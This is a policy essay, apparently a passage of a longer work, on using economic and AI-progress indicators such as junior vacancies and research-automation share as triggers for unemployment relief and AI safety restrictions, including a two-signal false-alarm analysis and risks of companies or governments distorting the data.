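Several groups are trying to improve the economic data that relief triggers would use. In 2025, a committee of the American Economic Association published a report on measuring AI's effects. The UK has an AI Economics Institute, and *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) proposes that the European Commission set up a counterpart that publishes live dashboards. Anthropic has proposed a tracking unit that would do similar work for the US government.

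Goodger and Wierzbicka describe a workshop in Brussels in June 2026 at which economists, officials and civil society groups chose four priority indicators:

- vacancies for junior jobs
- AI exposure and adoption in each occupation
- changes in the structure of firms that AI has caused
- the labour share of GDP

Junior vacancies are the best of these for an early relief trigger, because they could reveal a hiring freeze before unemployment rises. The labour share measures the loss more directly but is slower. The other two depend on information that AI companies and employers hold. Goodger and Wierzbicka want the law to give researchers access to AI companies' usage data, partly because these companies benefit if people think AI in the workplace is inevitable.

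In the United States, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their jobs to the Labor Department every quarter. The reports would cover layoffs, hiring, retraining and positions left unfilled because of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. The data on unfilled positions would probably be the most valuable, since unemployment claims miss them. But quarterly reports would be slower than weekly claims, so the bill would help more with identifying the cause of job changes than with detecting them quickly.

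GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. Employers also have reasons to give misleading answers. Blaming AI can make job cuts look like modernisation to investors, while denying its role avoids public anger.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would add questions about AI to federal surveys and require employers to disclose whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that an economist from the Mercatus Center, speaking at a Senate hearing on the bill, suggested adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file. This might help more than the bill's own measures, because it would give a near-complete count of jobs by occupation. That count could settle why the fall in young workers' employment looks so much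 larger in ADP's records than in the government's survey. It would still arrive about five months late if it came out with today's employer tax records.

Both bills have bipartisan support, but progress has been slow. Senators introduced the Clarity Act in November 2025, and House members followed in June 2026 (Office of Rep. Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). The PREPARE Act dates from December 2025, and its sponsors were still asking for support at the hearing in July. Both bills will expire if they have not become law when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

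### Should a trigger act automatically?

With an automatic trigger, legislators can have the political argument when there is no emergency. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. If legislators start negotiating only after a warning, a similar delay could use up most of the time they have left to act.

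A trigger law would have to pass the same Senate, but agreement may be easier to reach in advance. People disagree about whether to slow AI research partly because they disagree about how fast the research will go. IFP suggests that concrete thresholds could help them compromise. Someone who thinks AI will never double the pace of research gives up little by accepting a rule that applies only if it does.

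In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from RAND, a US research organisation, warn against treating indicators as "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to choose in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They would instead use indicators to structure a continuing assessment.

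The lack of a policy response can be used to argue both for and against binding rules. Passing a law exam turned out not to be dangerous, so a rule that restricted AI at that point would have been a mistake. But governments might also have ignored a milestone that did matter, and a binding rule is meant to prevent that.

RAND's objection about choosing thresholds is harder to answer. Sarma and colleagues themselves suggest that planners should revise their assumptions once AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues give two figures for Anthropic that could be used to measure this share, and only the first exceeds 50%. AI wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision was 26% in August, up from 1% in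 March.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic publishes measures of this kind but has not said what values would lead it to limit the work. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for the overall pace of AI progress, but someone still has to decide how the published measures relate to that threshold.

RAND's review also argues that security measures should respond to demonstrated AI capabilities, and economic adjustment to observable effects. An automatic rule is easier to defend for relief because unemployment has a settled definition, governments have decades of experience with it, and paying benefits too early does limited damage. For AI safety, the metrics are new and a mistaken restriction could be expensive.

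### A fast signal for an inquiry and a second one for action

A compromise is to start an inquiry automatically when a fast but unreliable signal appears, and require a second signal before any costly action. IFP's proposal is close to this. Crossing one of its risk thresholds would make the government and companies consider moving resources from automated research to safety, but would not commit them to it.

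A second signal is useful because most alarms about a rare event are false, even when the test is good. Suppose a dangerous acceleration has a 2% chance of beginning in any year. The first signal detects 90% of real accelerations and gives a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. In 1,000 such years, there would be 20 accelerations, of which the signal would detect 18, and 980 ordinary years with 98 false alarms. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or 16%, would be real.

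If a second signal detects 80% of real accelerations, gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and makes its errors independently of the first, both signals go off in 14.4 of the 20 real cases and 4.9 of the 980 others. When both go off, the chance that the danger is real rises to 14.4/19.3 = 75%.

| Chance that an acceleration begins that year | Chance that it is real after the first signal | Chance that it is real after both signals |
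|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 75% |
| 5% | 32% | 88% |
| 20% | 69% | 97% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

The bottom rows apply to someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecasts, and in those rows the first alarm is already likely to be real. Much of the disagreement about how to respond to an alarm therefore comes from disagreement about how likely the danger was beforehand.

The second signal has a price. Together the two detect only 72% of real accelerations, compared with 90% for the first alone. Whether that is worth it depends on the costs. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm and B the net benefit of acting on a real one. Acting is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds

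C/(B + C)

If B is three times C, the government should act only when the chance exceeds 25%. In the 2% case, the chance is below that after the first alarm but well above it after both. If B is 20 times C, the chance has to exceed only about 5%, so the government should act on the first alarm without waiting for the second. An inquiry costs so little that even a 16% chance is more than enough to justify one.

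The two signals' errors must be independent. If a false alarm from the first signal made a false alarm from the second 40% likely, two alarms would be real only 27% of the time in the 2% case. Two measures from the same company's records could easily be wrong for the same reason, such as counting trivial code. An audit by people who design their own tests would be a better second signal.

GDP has independent errors too, but on the invented paths it signalled late or not at all. Suppose instead that a law already existed, the company published its test at the end of July of year 1, and auditors took three months to check it. If the safeguards then took six weeks, they would be ready in mid-December. That would be in time even if the point of no return came at the end of year 1, but only by about two weeks.

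The inquiry also needs qualified people who are ready to start. IFP proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, have a budget of at least $84 million a year and place some of its staff inside the leading companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest something similar, modeled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

A safety trigger's second stage should also specify what happens to the computing power it frees. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% within a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A rule that restricted only the most dangerous model could therefore leave the total amount of research almost unchanged.

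For relief, the first signal could be a rise in weekly unemployment claims or a fall in junior hiring. States would then have to test their payment systems and prepare staff. Payments could start later, once the Sahm rule is triggered. A false alarm at the first stage would cost states some overtime pay, but preparing early could prevent delays like those workers faced in 2020.

### Companies and governments could distort the numbers

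AI companies currently have reasons to exaggerate how much of their research they have automated, because it impresses investors and recruits. If the same figure could trigger restrictions, they would have reasons to understate it. A company could record research computing as customer service, or have an employee approve each result so that the work no longer counted as autonomous.

Benchmarks have already had this problem. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and entered it in a public ranking, but released a substantially different version. Outside auditors, common definitions and protection for whistleblowers would make such tactics harder. Using several measures would also help, because a company that hid its research computing would still have to explain why its models were improving so fast.

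Governments can put pressure on the agencies that produce official statistics. President Trump dismissed the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, on 1 August 2025, alleging without evidence that the job figures were rigged. The dismissal gives statisticians a reason to fear publishing bad news. It does not show that anyone has altered a number since, and commissioners do not calculate the figures themselves.

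An automatic trigger would add a financial motive to misreport the data. If benefits increased at 8.5% unemployment, a government would save billions of dollars by reporting 8.4%. Argentina had a similar incentive, because its payments on some bonds rose with official inflation. In 2007 the government replaced officials responsible for the price index, and official inflation then stayed far below private estimates for years. The International Monetary Fund censured the country in 2013.

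A government could interfere with an indicator without falsifying it, by cutting a survey's budget, postponing a release or changing a definition. A relief law could guard against this by fixing the method in advance and naming a substitute source, such as state unemployment claims or private payroll records, to use if the official figure is late or its definition changes.

If a two-stage trigger requires both signals before action is taken, anyone who can suppress one of them can block action. A safer design would let either signal start an inquiry and would require the investigators to publish their reasons if they decided against action.

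### Preparing before the evidence is in

*We Must Act Now*, a July 2026 public statement about AI's economic disruption, argues that governments should prepare before the evidence is in. At a workshop a year earlier, participants disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration of AI research was. CSET's report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, still concludes that the possibility of a major strategic surprise justifies preparing now.

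The argument is strongest for things that take a long time to build. Sarma and colleagues think relief can wait until job losses are visible, but that the programmes to deliver it need years of legislative and administrative work. In the earlier example, a relief law already in place saved five months, far more than any faster statistic could.

The objection is that preparation can also do harm that is easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues point out that rules written too early can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research that nobody will know was missing. They add that the threat of catastrophe can justify almost any precaution if people take the reasoning far enough. They and IFP therefore favour steps that would be useful even if AI progress slowed.

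Better payment systems, occupation codes in wage records and a competent AI testing agency all pass that test, but a standing restriction on AI research would not. A law that imposes restrictions only after a confirmed warning falls in between, because it would cost little unless the warning came. Most of the money spent before then would go to measurement, which governments need anyway to find out whether AI research is accelerating.
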